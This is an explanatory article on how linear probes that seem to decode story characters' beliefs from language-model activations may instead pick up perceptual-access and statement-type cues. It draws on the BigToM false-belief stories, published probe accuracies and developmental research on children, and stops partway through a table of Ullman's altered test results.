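# Confounds in probing language models for belief states: perceptual access cues and world-state leakage

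## What a belief probe is and what it is trained on

A belief probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activity of a language model to predict what a character in a story believes. The model reads a short story and then a statement about it, such as "the milk pitcher contains oat milk". The probe takes some of the numbers the model has computed by that point and returns the probability that the character believes the statement. When a probe does well on stories outside its training set, researchers often conclude that the model keeps track of the character's belief, but the probe could instead be detecting a much simpler property of the text that correlates with the belief in the stories typically used.

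This work is part of the study of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Here, a belief is something a character holds about the world of the story. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) instead uses "belief states" in a Bayesian sense, to mean a predictor's probabilities over the hidden states of the process that generates its data.

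### The false-belief task

The classic test is the false-belief task from developmental psychology, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people have their own beliefs. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe it in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a child watches a protagonist put an object in one place, then watches someone move it while the protagonist is away. The child then has to say where the protagonist will look. A child who goes by their own knowledge will name the new place. If the protagonist had watched the move, the answer would be uninformative, because the protagonist's belief would match the object's actual location.

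*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) contains a version for machines that is a useful running example. Noor, a barista, gets an order for a cappuccino with oat milk and fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or does not. If she sees it, the story is a true-belief item, because her belief matches the final state of the world (almond milk). If she does not, it is a false-belief item, because she still thinks the pitcher holds oat milk.

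Early results from giving language models such tests were hard to interpret. GPT-4 reached human level on published false-belief tests, but its training data probably included them. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could pass a test about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" but fail when the bag was made transparent. Later work, which Keller and Eisenmann also review, traced many of those failures to poor knowledge of the physical world (a model may not infer that people can see into a transparent bag) rather than to trouble with beliefs. Neither right nor wrong answers establish what a model represents, which is one reason to examine its internal activations. Another reason, given in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), is that a model may attribute the wrong belief to someone without the error appearing in its text.

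### Activations and the linear probe

A typical language model, a Transformer, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector. Each layer adds its results to a running total for every token, called the residual stream. Activations are all the numbers the model computes while processing an input. They vary with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

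A probe can be trained on activations from many places in a model. Llama-2-70B, the largest model in the experiments of Bortoletto and colleagues, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in total, and its residual stream holds 8,192 numbers per token. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) established the approach for this line of work. In it, Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained a separate probe on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Bortoletto and colleagues instead used the residual stream, across twelve models, because it combines the outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks and feeds directly into the model's output. Both groups took the activations at the last token. A token's vector can draw only on the text up to that token, so the last one is the natural place to look for something that depends on the whole story and the whole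 statement.

The probe itself is almost always logistic regression:

p = σ(W·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the vector of activations, W contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products and b, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive sum gives a probability above one half, which counts as "true". Geometrically, W is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe divides that space in two with a flat boundary perpendicular to W. "Linearly decodable" means that one such boundary separates most of the true cases from most of the false ones.

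Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average cross-entropy loss and does not change the language model. For an example with label y (1 for true, 0 for false), the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. If the probe gives "true" a probability p of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when the label is "true" and about 2.3 when it is "false". After training, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on held-out stories.

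The held-out test matters because the datasets are small. The usual task has 200 story templates with two endings and two statements each, which gives 800 story–statement pairs. A probe with 8,192 weights can usually fit any labels on 800 examples, so its training accuracy is not evidence that it has learned anything general. The four pairs from each template must also stay on the same side of the split, since they share nearly all their words. Bortoletto and colleagues found that their probes on early layers overfit, often within ten training steps, and scored below chance on held-out items. They report that Zhu and colleagues' code raises all below-chance scores to 50%, so a flat early region in a published accuracy map can hide probes that did worse than guessing.

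### Two labels for each statement

Every pair of story and statement gets two labels. The protagonist label records whether the statement is true according to the character. The oracle label records whether it is true according to someone who knows everything in the story. Two variables also describe each pair. Perceptual access, a, is 1 if the character witnessed the event that changed the world and 0 if not. Statement type, s, is 1 if the statement names the changed state and 0 if it names the original one. Noor's story has four combinations of a and s.

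| End of the story | Statement: the pitcher contains | a | s | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | 1 | 1 | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | 1 | 0 | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | 0 | 1 | false | true |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | 0 | 0 | true | false |

Each label is true in two rows out of four, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Changing the end of the story flips both protagonist labels but not the oracle labels. Zhu and colleagues trained one probe for each label, and also a four-way probe that predicts the row (25% by guessing). Probes on their best attention heads were much more accurate for the oracle label than for the protagonist label.

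The names need some care. Zhu and colleagues describe the oracle label as the model's own belief, hence "self" in their title. What the label records is a fact about the story, and whether that fact amounts to something the model believes is a further claim. The labels also assume that the statement refers to the end of the story, although "the pitcher contains oat milk" was true for a while in both versions. Bortoletto and colleagues tried a prompt that spelled out the time, which did not help the probes. (Their explanation of it contains a slip: it has a Noor who missed the swap ending up with a belief in almond milk, the reverse of the table above.)

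### BigToM

The stories in both studies come from BigToM, a benchmark that Gandhi and colleagues built because earlier test sets were, they found, too small or ambiguous, or lacked enough control conditions, to show where a model goes wrong. They wrote the causal structure first, then had GPT-4 write one sentence for each slot. The template begins with a context and a desire (Noor, the coffee shop, the order). Next come a percept or action that gives the character an initial belief, and a sentence that states this belief. A causal event then changes the state of the world, and two alternative sentences follow, one in which the character notices the event and one in which the character does not. By choosing which sentences to include, the researchers turned each of 200 templates into 25 conditions, for 5,000 items in total.

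The belief probes mostly use the Forward Belief condition, in which the reader must infer the character's belief from what the character perceived. The true-belief and false-belief versions of a story are identical up to the sentence about noticing. Both include the phrase "while Noor is attending to another task", so in the true-belief version Noor sees the swap despite being busy with something else.

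BigToM also contains controls in which nothing relevant to the belief changes. Instead of the swap, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the drink, and she either notices or doesn't. The pitcher holds oat milk throughout, so her belief is true either way. These controls are useful because they keep the language of noticing but make it irrelevant to the belief. They are rather easy, though, because the answer options still refer to the event that was removed. In one control, the question is whether a baker believes his oven is hot or has cooled after a power outage, but the story contains no outage. A model can reject the second option simply because nothing in the text matches it, and four of the five models that Gandhi and colleagues tested on the Forward Belief controls scored 98% or more. The standard probing data include only the true-belief and false-belief versions, not the controls.

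Another pair of conditions includes or omits the sentence that states the initial belief. Including it had a large effect on the models of the time. When the story stated that Noor believed the pitcher contained oat milk, GPT-3.5's accuracy on true-belief items fell from 81% to 35%, because it kept giving the stated belief after Noor had watched the swap. Zhu and colleagues left the sentence out.

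The items are of decent quality. Two authors checked 100 templates and judged that 92% and 96% followed the intended structure, and the team estimates that about 3% of items contain common-sense errors. They also acknowledge that the items have similar syntax. This is a minor flaw in a question-answering test but a more serious one for a probe, because a linear classifier can use the regular sentence form as a cue.

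Researchers have nevertheless continued to use BigToM. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) ran 1,000 of its Forward Belief scenarios on Gemma-3-4B. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies the two-label scheme and the one-probe-per-head method to a model given videos of characters in a grid world.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general method, in which a classifier learns to predict a property of interest from a model's activations. Researchers first used it to study grammar and word meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that work from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and they warn that conclusions drawn from its presence still need careful thought.

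A probe trained on labels for Noor's belief may not detect that belief. Training finds whatever direction in the activations best separates the two classes of examples, and the probe could rely on any variable that separates them equally well. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar problem with probes for truth, which Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined. The probes did well on plain statements and poorly on negated ones, which suggests that they had learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training set. The 2025 paper still defends probing because failure is informative. If every probe fails, the activations are likely to contain neither the property nor its proxies. This defence seems right, but it doesn't help to interpret a probe that succeeds.

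The other gap is between the information present in a model and the information it uses. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained in separate steps, and the probe's accuracy does not reveal whether the model uses the same information to produce its output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when its values were random noise, irrelevant to the task the model had learned.

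*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues' probes could decode the protagonist's belief and the state of the world separately, "meaning that the model keeps the two perspectives apart". That conclusion follows only if nothing else in the stories could explain the decoding. A confound is a variable that varies with the belief label in the dataset and could produce the probe's accuracy by itself. Gandhi and colleagues guarded against one when they scored the models' answers. They credited a model with a false-belief item only if it also passed the true-belief version, because a model that had missed the swap would still give the correct false-belief answer, "oat milk", for the wrong reason.

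Four alternative explanations recur in work on probes that appear to decode belief. The probe may decode only perceptual access, meaning whether Noor saw the swap, and not what she concluded from it. It may respond to phrases such as "does not see", which appear whenever a character is about to be wrong. It may depend on order of mention, because the original state comes first in the story and the changed state last. Or it may track the actual state of the world, which matches Noor's belief in every true-belief item.

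Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires an experiment on the model itself. In an interchange intervention, a researcher predicts how the model's answer should change, then copies some of the activations from its run on one input into its run on another. Suppose the model is given both Noor stories and asked what she believes is in the pitcher. If some group of heads encodes her belief, copying their activations from the "sees" run into the "does not see" run should change the answer from oat milk to almond milk. If it does, the copied activations influence the model's answer, which probe accuracy cannot establish. But the answer would change in the same way if those heads encoded only that Noor saw her coworker, so attributing the change to belief requires two inputs that differ only in belief. *CoSToM* (2026) uses a related method, in which a second copy of the model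 receives activations from a dialogue and answers questions about the speakers' mental states. This tests what can be read out of the activations, much as a probe does.

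## How far two simple variables explain the standard results

The two variables in the table above, whether Noor saw the swap (perceptual access, a) and which milk the statement names (statement type, s), completely determine both labels. We can therefore work out how well a probe would do on a model that represented a and s but not belief, and compare the result with published accuracies. The derivation below does not come from any of the papers and uses only the structure of their stories and labels.

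### Both labels from access and statement type

The oracle label equals s because the world changes in every story. At the end, the statement naming the changed state is true and the one naming the original state is false, regardless of what Noor saw.

The protagonist label is true exactly when a and s agree. If Noor saw the swap (a = 1), she believes the almond milk statement (s = 1). If she missed it (a = 0), she believes the oat milk statement (s = 0). Writing 1 for true and 0 for false:

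protagonist label = 1 − a − s + 2as

Neither a nor s alone predicts the label better than chance. Half the labels are true whether or not Noor sees the swap, and the same holds for each type of statement. The label depends on the product 2as, and a linear probe cannot multiply its inputs.

Suppose a model's activations contain a along one direction and s along another. A linear probe on them computes a score, w₁a + w₂s + b, and answers "true" when the score is positive. To get every row right, the score would have to rise with s when Noor saw the swap and fall with s when she missed it. But w₂ is a single number with a single sign. In one of the two belief conditions the score therefore moves the wrong way, and the probe can get at most one of the two statements right there. At best it scores 100% on one condition and 50% on the other, or 75% overall. The rule "true if a + s − 1.5 is positive"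 reaches this limit:

| a | s | Oracle label | Protagonist label | Score, a + s − 1.5 | Rule's answer | Matches protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | true | 0.5 | true | yes |
| 1 | 0 | false | false | −0.5 | false | yes |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | −0.5 | false | yes |
| 0 | 0 | false | true | −1.5 | false | no |

Other linear rules move the error to a different row, but none removes it. Information about the story's topic doesn't raise the limit either, because it adds the same amount to the scores of all four pairs from a template, which is equivalent to changing b.

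A trained linear probe will usually score well below 75%, because the one row that the rule in the table gets wrong is also the row furthest from its boundary, and cross-entropy loss penalises confident errors heavily. On a balanced training set that contains only a and s, logistic regression reaches its lowest loss with all weights at zero and a probability of one half for every pair. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran essentially this experiment on synthetic data. They embedded two binary variables in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to detect whether the two were equal. Linear probes scored 50.1%, while quadratic probes, which can also use products of pairs of activations, scored 100%. So a linear probe on an attention head that encoded only a and s should have a protagonist accuracy of about 50%, and no linear rule could exceed 75%.

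The four-way label is different because it has one class for each row of the table, which makes it equivalent to the pair (a, s). A four-way linear probe computes a separate score for each class and picks the highest. For example, each class can gain a point for matching the actual value of a, lose a point for not matching it, and be scored the same way on s. The correct class then scores 2, two of the others score 0 and the last scores −2, so the probe always picks the correct class. Each score is linear in a and s, but picking the highest is a non-linear step, which lets the probe make distinctions that a single linear boundary cannot. A four-way probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even if the model has no belief variable.

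### The published accuracies

Zhu and colleagues' study of Mistral-7B-Instruct is the natural place to apply this. The model has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). For their statistical analysis, they trained each head's probes on 100 random splits of the data and averaged the accuracies. The table compares the accuracy of their best head for each label with the accuracy a linear probe could reach from a and s alone.

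| Label | Chance | Limit from a and s alone | Best head | Mean accuracy | True-belief items | False-belief items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50% | 100% | layer 14, head 31 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Protagonist | 50% | 75%, split 100/50 | layer 10, head 16 | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Four-way | 25% | 100% | layer 12, head 27 | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

The variable s alone is enough to explain the oracle result. A head that registers which of the two states the statement names will produce it. Since s does not depend on what Noor saw, accuracy should be the same in both belief conditions, and it is. A head that registered only whether the statement named the last-mentioned state would do equally well.

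### Why the four-way result is weak evidence

Zhu and colleagues present the four-way probe as the richer finding, because single heads appear to encode both perspectives jointly, including whether the two agree. The probe's accuracy is 79.0%, well above the 25% chance level. But the character and the omniscient reader agree when the character saw the change, so whether they agree is the same variable as a.

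A probe can also easily reach this figure without any representation of belief. Suppose that s, which milk the statement names, can be decoded from a head with 97% accuracy, and that a, whether the last sentence contains "sees" or "does not see", can be decoded with about 81% accuracy. If the errors are independent, a four-way probe will be right about 79% of the time.

The published figures suggest that the four-way probes are doing roughly this. A correct four-way answer always includes a correct protagonist label, so the four-way probe on head 27 of layer 12 must get the protagonist label right at least 79.0% of the time. Yet the probe trained on that head for the protagonist label alone cannot have averaged more than 76.5%, since the head is not among the ten best for that label. The same is true of all ten of the best four-way heads, which are in layers 12 to 16, whereas the ten best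 protagonist heads are all in layer 10. The dedicated probe should have decoded belief about as well as the four-way probe did if belief were available along a single direction in these heads. But the four-way probe has an advantage if the heads represent a and s separately, because it can combine them when it picks the highest score. The gaps are only a few percentage points, so this evidence is merely suggestive.

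Plots of activations raise the same problem. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, the study of a video model, plots belief representations that fall into four clusters, and interprets the clusters as a sign that the model separates perspectives and infers beliefs. But any two binary variables that a model encodes separately will give four clusters.

### Why the protagonist result is harder to dismiss

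Most of Mistral's heads did no better than chance on the protagonist label, as expected from the derivation for heads that encode a, s or neither. The exceptions were a group of heads in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues reported accuracies above 80% for this group in their main results, but averaged over 100 splits, the best head reached 78.3% and the tenth best 76.5%.

They tested these averages against a baseline of 75%, and all ten heads passed after correction for multiple comparisons. They did not explain the choice of baseline, but it is correct, because 75% is the highest accuracy a linear rule on a and s can reach. The test is less convincing than the p-values suggest because the 100 splits all reuse the same stories. The narrow confidence interval around 78.3% (77.4% to 79.2%) therefore reflects only the variation between splits of those stories, not the variation to expect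 with new stories.

The interval implies that accuracy varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, which is what a validation set of about 80 story–statement pairs would produce. If that was a fifth of the data, the full set had about 400 pairs, or 100 templates. This fits with the rest of the paper. BigToM has 200 templates, and the paper evaluates the model's answers on 100 stories per condition, which it keeps out of the probing data. With 400 pairs, the margin of error for new stories is about 4 points either way, before allowing for head 16 being the best of 1,024. So the data do not firmly establish that any head exceeds 75%.

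The split between belief conditions is much better evidence. A linear rule on a and s cannot score above 50% in both conditions, whatever its overall accuracy. Head 16 scored 80.7% on true-belief items and 76.2% on false-belief items. Head 10 of the same layer, which had the largest gap of the ten heads, scored 82.9% and 70.5%. With about 200 pairs per condition, the margin of error is roughly 6 points, so all four scores are well above 50%, and picking the best heads could not account for a difference that large.

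The reported intervals rule out the possibility that each condition averages 75% because the probe learns a rule that scores 100% on one condition and 50% on the other, with the higher-scoring condition varying across random splits of the data. Accuracy on each condition would then vary by about 25 points around its mean, but the true-belief interval for head 16 implies a standard deviation of only about 6 points.

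Some heads in layer 10 therefore seem to carry a feature that depends on a and s together, which the overall accuracy does not show. Zhu and colleagues also found linear representations in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, and these were again stronger for the oracle label. Bortoletto and colleagues found that representations of others' beliefs improve substantially with model size and fine-tuning, so Mistral's narrow margin over 75% is probably not typical of larger models. Higher accuracy is stronger evidence that some combined feature exists, but it does not show what that feature is.

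### What the combined feature could be

Any feature that takes one value when a and s agree and another when they differ would give these labels. The obvious candidate for what the head encodes is whether the statement matches what Noor thinks, but at least two simpler features would give the same labels in most of these stories.

The first variable is whether the last sentence of the story agrees with the statement. In one BigToM story, the flowers of a florist named Aiko wilt overnight. The false-belief version ends "Aiko does not notice the wilted flowers in the vase." A reader with no notion of perception, who ignores the verb, would take this sentence as denying that there are wilted flowers. That reader would call "the vase contains wilted flowers" false and "the vase contains fresh flowers" true. When Aiko does notice the flowers, the same reader would take the sentence as affirming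 that they exist and reverse both answers. All four answers match the protagonist label, although the reader has not attributed a belief to anyone and is wrong about the actual flowers in the false-belief version.

The second is cruder and depends on tone. To generate the stories, Gandhi and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for an event that moves an object to "another extreme state", and it usually supplied a mishap. Zhu and colleagues print 33 false-belief stories (those in which steering the model corrected its answer), and in about 30 of them the changed state is plainly the bad one: torn nets, crushed tomatoes, a ruined canvas. The statement naming the changed state is therefore usually negative in tone, and the last sentence is grammatically negative when the character misses the event. The protagonist label is true when exactly one of the two is negative. It is true for "does not see" with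 an intact net and for "sees" with a torn net, and false for the other two combinations. Noor's story is an exception, since almond milk is no worse in itself than oat milk.

A language model might compute whether exactly one of two sentences is negative even if it has no use for the result. This function is called exclusive or (XOR), and Newgas (2025) shows in *Compressed Computation* how it can become readable as a by-product. He trained a small network with one layer of neurons to compute a different function, AND, for every pair of 100 binary inputs, of which only a few were active at a time. Each neuron ended up with only two weight values, one positive and one negative, scattered across the inputs. For any given pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the sign of their weight on each input. Each group responds differently to the four combinations of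 inputs, so one weighted sum of the groups' outputs gives AND and another gives XOR, with some error from the other active inputs. A linear probe on this layer could recover XOR even though training never rewarded the network for computing it.

Newgas cites an earlier observation that XOR directions are common in language models, and offers his circuit as a possible explanation. He also finds that reading out XOR takes considerably larger weights than reading out one of the original inputs, so a probe with a penalty on large weights tends to pick out the simple variable when both fit the labels. This tendency offers no protection in the belief task, because no simple variable fits the protagonist label and the probe can succeed only by finding a combination. The result comes from a toy network, not Mistral, and establishes only that a readable combination need not be one the model computed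 for a purpose.

Asked directly what the character believes, with two options to choose from, Mistral was right on 95% of true-belief items but only 33% of false-belief items. The best protagonist probe scored 76.2% on false-belief items, far better than the model whose activations it used. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong representation of the oracle's view outweighs a weaker one of the protagonist's. The same gap would appear if the protagonist representation were a by-product that the model never uses, so Mistral's answers do not distinguish the two explanations. The paper's steering experiments are relevant to this question, because adding the four-way direction improved the false-belief answers, but that direction comes from the probe that needs only a and s.

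### Non-linear probes

Zhu and colleagues also tried a more powerful probe on each head, a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with one hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracies rose overall. They conclude that some heads can be decoded linearly while others contain more complex structure.

For the protagonist label there is a simpler explanation. An MLP can compute the agreement between a and s by itself, and two hidden units are enough:

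h₁ = max(0, a + s − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − a − s)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 when a and s are equal and 0 when they differ. A non-linear probe could therefore reach 100% accuracy on the protagonist label from a head that encodes only a and s, as Lee and Kondor's quadratic probes did. The improvement over the linear probes is expected if many heads contain both variables and few contain their combination.

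*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) describes what looks like the same thing in grammar. MLP probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately than linear probes, but they often mislabelled singular proper nouns as plural, an error the linear probes made much less often. The paper suggests that the MLP probes picked up signs of plurality and of being a proper noun separately and then combined them, which linear probes are less able to do.

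There is still a case for non-linear probes. Lee and Kondor argue that the choice of linear probes is partly a convention. If a probe must be simple and its success should not depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its information, then polynomials of any fixed degree qualify, and linear probes are the degree-one case. Some properties are products of simpler ones. Subject–verb agreement, for example, depends on whether the two words match in number. When Lee and Kondor combined separate probe scores for the subject and the verb in the language model Pythia-410m, a linear combination reached 0.755 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a simple product form reached 0.955.

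This argument can show that the ingredients of a property are present, but not that a model represents belief. Most of the inference in a false-belief task is the step from "she did not see the swap" and "the statement names oat milk" to "she would accept the statement". If the probe makes that inference, its accuracy is not evidence that the model does.

### What the gradients respond to

Zhu and colleagues also asked which words in a story the probe directions depend on. They gave Mistral the story and projected the activations of the best heads onto the four-way probe's direction for "protagonist true, oracle false". They then computed the gradient of that projection with respect to each input token, which measures how strongly a small change to the token would change the projection.

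The gradients were large for the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the world, and the sentence about whether the character perceived that event. Zhu and colleagues point out that a reader could infer both the character's belief and the true state from these elements. This shows that the heads respond to relevant parts of the story, and it would be evidence against the probe relying on accidental differences in punctuation or length.

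The gradient pattern does not favour belief over a and s, however. In the derivation, "protagonist true, oracle false" is the row with a = 0 and s = 0, and detecting a = 0 requires sensitivity to the perception sentence, so both explanations require it. The size of a gradient also does not show how the head combines that sentence with the rest of the story. The gradients are also strong on the character's desire, which has no obvious place in the inference. Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk, but her belief about the pitcher depends on what she put in it and what she saw happen to it. This suggests that the direction responds more generally to the main content of the story. The published heatmaps cover only the belief directions. The same measurement for a probe trained only on a would be a useful comparison, since similar heatmaps would mean that the gradients cannot distinguish the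 two.

The comparison across tasks could be more informative. Besides Forward Belief, Zhu and colleagues probed Forward Action, in which the reader must predict what the character will do next, and Backward Belief, in which the reader must infer the belief from what the character does. Heads that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and their probe directions were similar. This is unsurprising for Forward Action, because the perception sentence is still there and the label again depends on whether a and s agree. Backward Belief is a better test because its stories replace the perception sentence with an action, such as Mei diving for an oyster that an octopus has already emptied. A probe that relied only on "does not see" should not transfer to these stories. But the similar directions come from the four-way probes, which must encode s as well as a. Because s is the same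 in all three tasks, the directions would be somewhat similar even if the tasks had nothing else in common.

### Stories in which nothing changes

The derivation works only because the world changes in every story in the data. If the probing set also contained stories without a change, the oracle label would no longer equal s, and the protagonist label would no longer depend on whether a and s agree.

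Zhu and colleagues do not appear to have probed models on BigToM's controls, such as the story with the musician. The instructions published with their code list probing commands for the forward and backward tasks but none for the controls.

The competing explanations predict different results on these controls. Here, a now stands for whether Noor notices the musician. She believes the pitcher contains oat milk either way, so a probe that reads her belief should accept "oat milk" and reject "almond milk" in both versions. A probe that reads whether a and s agree would get both statements right when she doesn't notice the musician (100% accuracy) and both wrong when she does (0%). An oracle probe that reads only s would be wrong on every item, since it always accepts the statement about almond milk.

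The existing controls never mention almond milk, so the test would need a small change to them. The coworker could fill a second pitcher with almond milk, either with Noor watching or without her seeing it. The text would then mention both milks and still say whether Noor saw what happened, but her belief about her own pitcher would stay the same.

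## Telling what a character saw from what it believes

Perceptual access is the hardest confound to remove because it is part of how beliefs form. Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk because she saw the swap. A model that tracked her belief would have to work out whether she saw it, so it would represent her access somewhere in its activations. A researcher can balance tone, by contrast, across the two labels without removing anything the model needs. Access should therefore be decodable whether or not the model computes a belief, and the more useful evidence is how the model uses that information.

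### Three things a probe could detect

The probe may detect only access. In that case, the activations encode that Noor missed the swap, but the model does not use this to compute what Noor believes. A linear probe would score about 50% on the protagonist label, as derived above. A four-way probe could still do well. So could a probe trained to distinguish true-belief from false-belief stories, because in the standard data that distinction is identical to the access variable a.

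The probe may instead detect the output of an access rule, which says that a character is right about an event if they saw it and wrong if they didn't. A model can apply this rule using only the actual state of the world and whether the character saw the event. It picks the true answer if Noor saw the swap and the false one if she didn't, without working out what she thinks is in the pitcher.

Finally, the probe may detect the content of the belief. In this case, the model infers that Noor last knew the pitcher to contain oat milk and would therefore say "oat milk".

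The access rule and the belief content always agree in the standard stories because there are only two possible states. If Noor is wrong about the pitcher, she must think it holds oat milk. The rule and the belief content both produce the correct protagonist label in all four rows of the table, so even a probe with 100% accuracy could be using either one. A third option could separate them. Suppose Noor misses the swap and the statement is "the pitcher contains soy milk". A probe that reads her belief should reject the statement. The access rule gives no reason to treat soy milk differently from oat milk, since the pitcher contains neither.

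### Perceptual access reasoning in children

Developmental psychologists have argued about the same ambiguity since 2000. William Fabricius and his collaborators proposed that many four- and five-year-olds pass false-belief tasks without any concept of belief, using what they call perceptual access reasoning. In *True Belief Belies False Belief*, Hedger and Fabricius (2011) describe this reasoning as two rules. The first is that seeing leads to knowing and not seeing leads to not knowing. The second is that knowing leads to getting it right and not knowing leads to getting it wrong.

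In the classic story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a red cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a green one. A child using the two rules reasons that Maxi can't see the chocolate when he returns, so he doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. The red cupboard is the only wrong place available, so the child picks it by elimination and passes, without using the fact that Maxi last saw the chocolate there.

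Fabricius and a colleague tested this in 2003 by adding a third, irrelevant option to the standard tasks. Their studies included more than 150 five- and six-year-olds, many of whom passed the standard version but chose the irrelevant option in the new one. Another group tried a simpler three-option procedure and concluded that the hypothesis was false, a result that Fabricius disputes.

The more surprising prediction is that children should pass a true-belief task at three, fail it when slightly older, and pass it again once they understand belief. Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to the green cupboard, then leaves, and nothing happens while he is away. When he returns, he still knows where it is. Three-year-olds should pass because they just name the real location. Slightly older children, who apply the rules afresh when he returns, should reason that Maxi can't see the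 chocolate, so he doesn't know where it is and will go to the red cupboard.

Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues found this U-shaped pattern in three studies with 188 children, reported in *True or False* (2010). Giving each child one false-belief task and one true-belief task distinguishes the strategies, because only perceptual access reasoning predicts that a child will pass the first and fail the second. In the third study, 25% of children aged about five and a half passed only the false-belief task, 13% passed only the true-belief task, 58% passed both and 4% failed both. Hedger and Fabricius estimate that about 35% of five-year-olds understand belief, although about 75% pass the standard false-belief tasks.

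Critics reply that the true-belief question is odd because everyone present has just watched the object move. A child may wonder why an adult is asking where Maxi will look, and decide that it must be a trick question. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. In the baseline version, a cat saw a flower moved to a second box, left and came back. Children who had passed a false-belief task answered correctly about the cat only about 20% of the time.

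In another version, the researchers added a cow that had missed the move. This gave the question about the cat an obvious point, although the cat still left and returned. Neither the access rule nor naming the real location gives the correct answer for both animals. Children still answered both questions correctly well above chance. Their scores on the two questions were positively correlated (0.62 on the first trial and 0.44 on the second), whereas perceptual access reasoning predicts a negative correlation.

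Fabricius reanalysed these data in 2026 and found that the four-year-olds were at chance in the two-animal version and only the oldest children did well. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (Rakoczy and Schidelko, 2026) replies that he included children who had failed the initial false-belief task. Among those who passed it, every age group scored at least 75%. Excluding the children who failed seems fair, since a child using the access rule would also have passed the initial task. But the analysis of the two-animal version was exploratory, and changing the factors that Fabricius considers important, such as whether the cat leaves, also improved performance. Rakoczy and Schidelko accept that children may have a concept of belief and still sometimes use the simpler access rule.

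Whoever is right about children, the standard probing data contain no item on which the access rule gives the wrong answer. In BigToM's true-belief stories, Noor sees the swap at the end and never leaves, so the rule gives the right answer. The true-belief items that probing studies pair with false-belief items are therefore not the kind of control Fabricius had in mind.

### Stories in which access and belief come apart

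People can form beliefs about events without watching them, and they sometimes misunderstand what they watch. Four variations on Noor's story use these facts. In each, the coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and the variable *a* still records whether Noor saw the swap.

| Type of story | What happens | a | Noor believes the pitcher holds | Answer from the access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
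| Testimony | She misses the swap, but the coworker tells her about it | 0 | almond milk | oat milk |
| Inference from traces | She misses the swap, but finds oat milk in the sink and an empty almond carton by the pitcher | 0 | almond milk, probably | oat milk |
| Misperception | She watches the coworker refill the pitcher, but mistakes the almond carton for oat | 1 | oat milk | almond milk |
| Later misinformation | She sees the swap, but the coworker later tells her, falsely, that he has put the oat milk back | 1 | oat milk | almond milk |

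A probe that checks whether a and s agree would get both statements wrong in all four stories. A probe that reads the content of Noor's belief should do as well as on the standard stories. Few tests of belief probes give predictions that differ this much.

One objection is that the variable a defines access too narrowly, since Noor has access to the coworker's words and to the milk she sees in the sink. If "access" covers every source of information, cases involving testimony and traces no longer distinguish it from belief. But this broader notion has to include what she learned from each source, which makes it much closer to belief than a yes-or-no variable is. It still differs from belief if Noor hears the coworker and doesn't believe him.

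These stories have their own confounds. The testimony story mentions "almond milk" near the end, and the misinformation story mentions "oat milk" near the end, so a probe could succeed by picking the last state mentioned. The label for the story about traces is also less certain, because some readers may think Noor would not draw the conclusion. Balancing all of this requires a fully crossed set of stories.

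### How models answer when the story changes

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) is the best-known attempt to separate access from belief in a language model's answers. Ullman started from two stories that GPT-3.5 handled well. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model gave a 99% probability that she believes it contains chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The model gave a 98% probability that John believes the cat is in the basket. Ullman then changed the stories so that these answers were no longer right.

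| Change to the story | Answer GPT-3.5 preferred | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend tells Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
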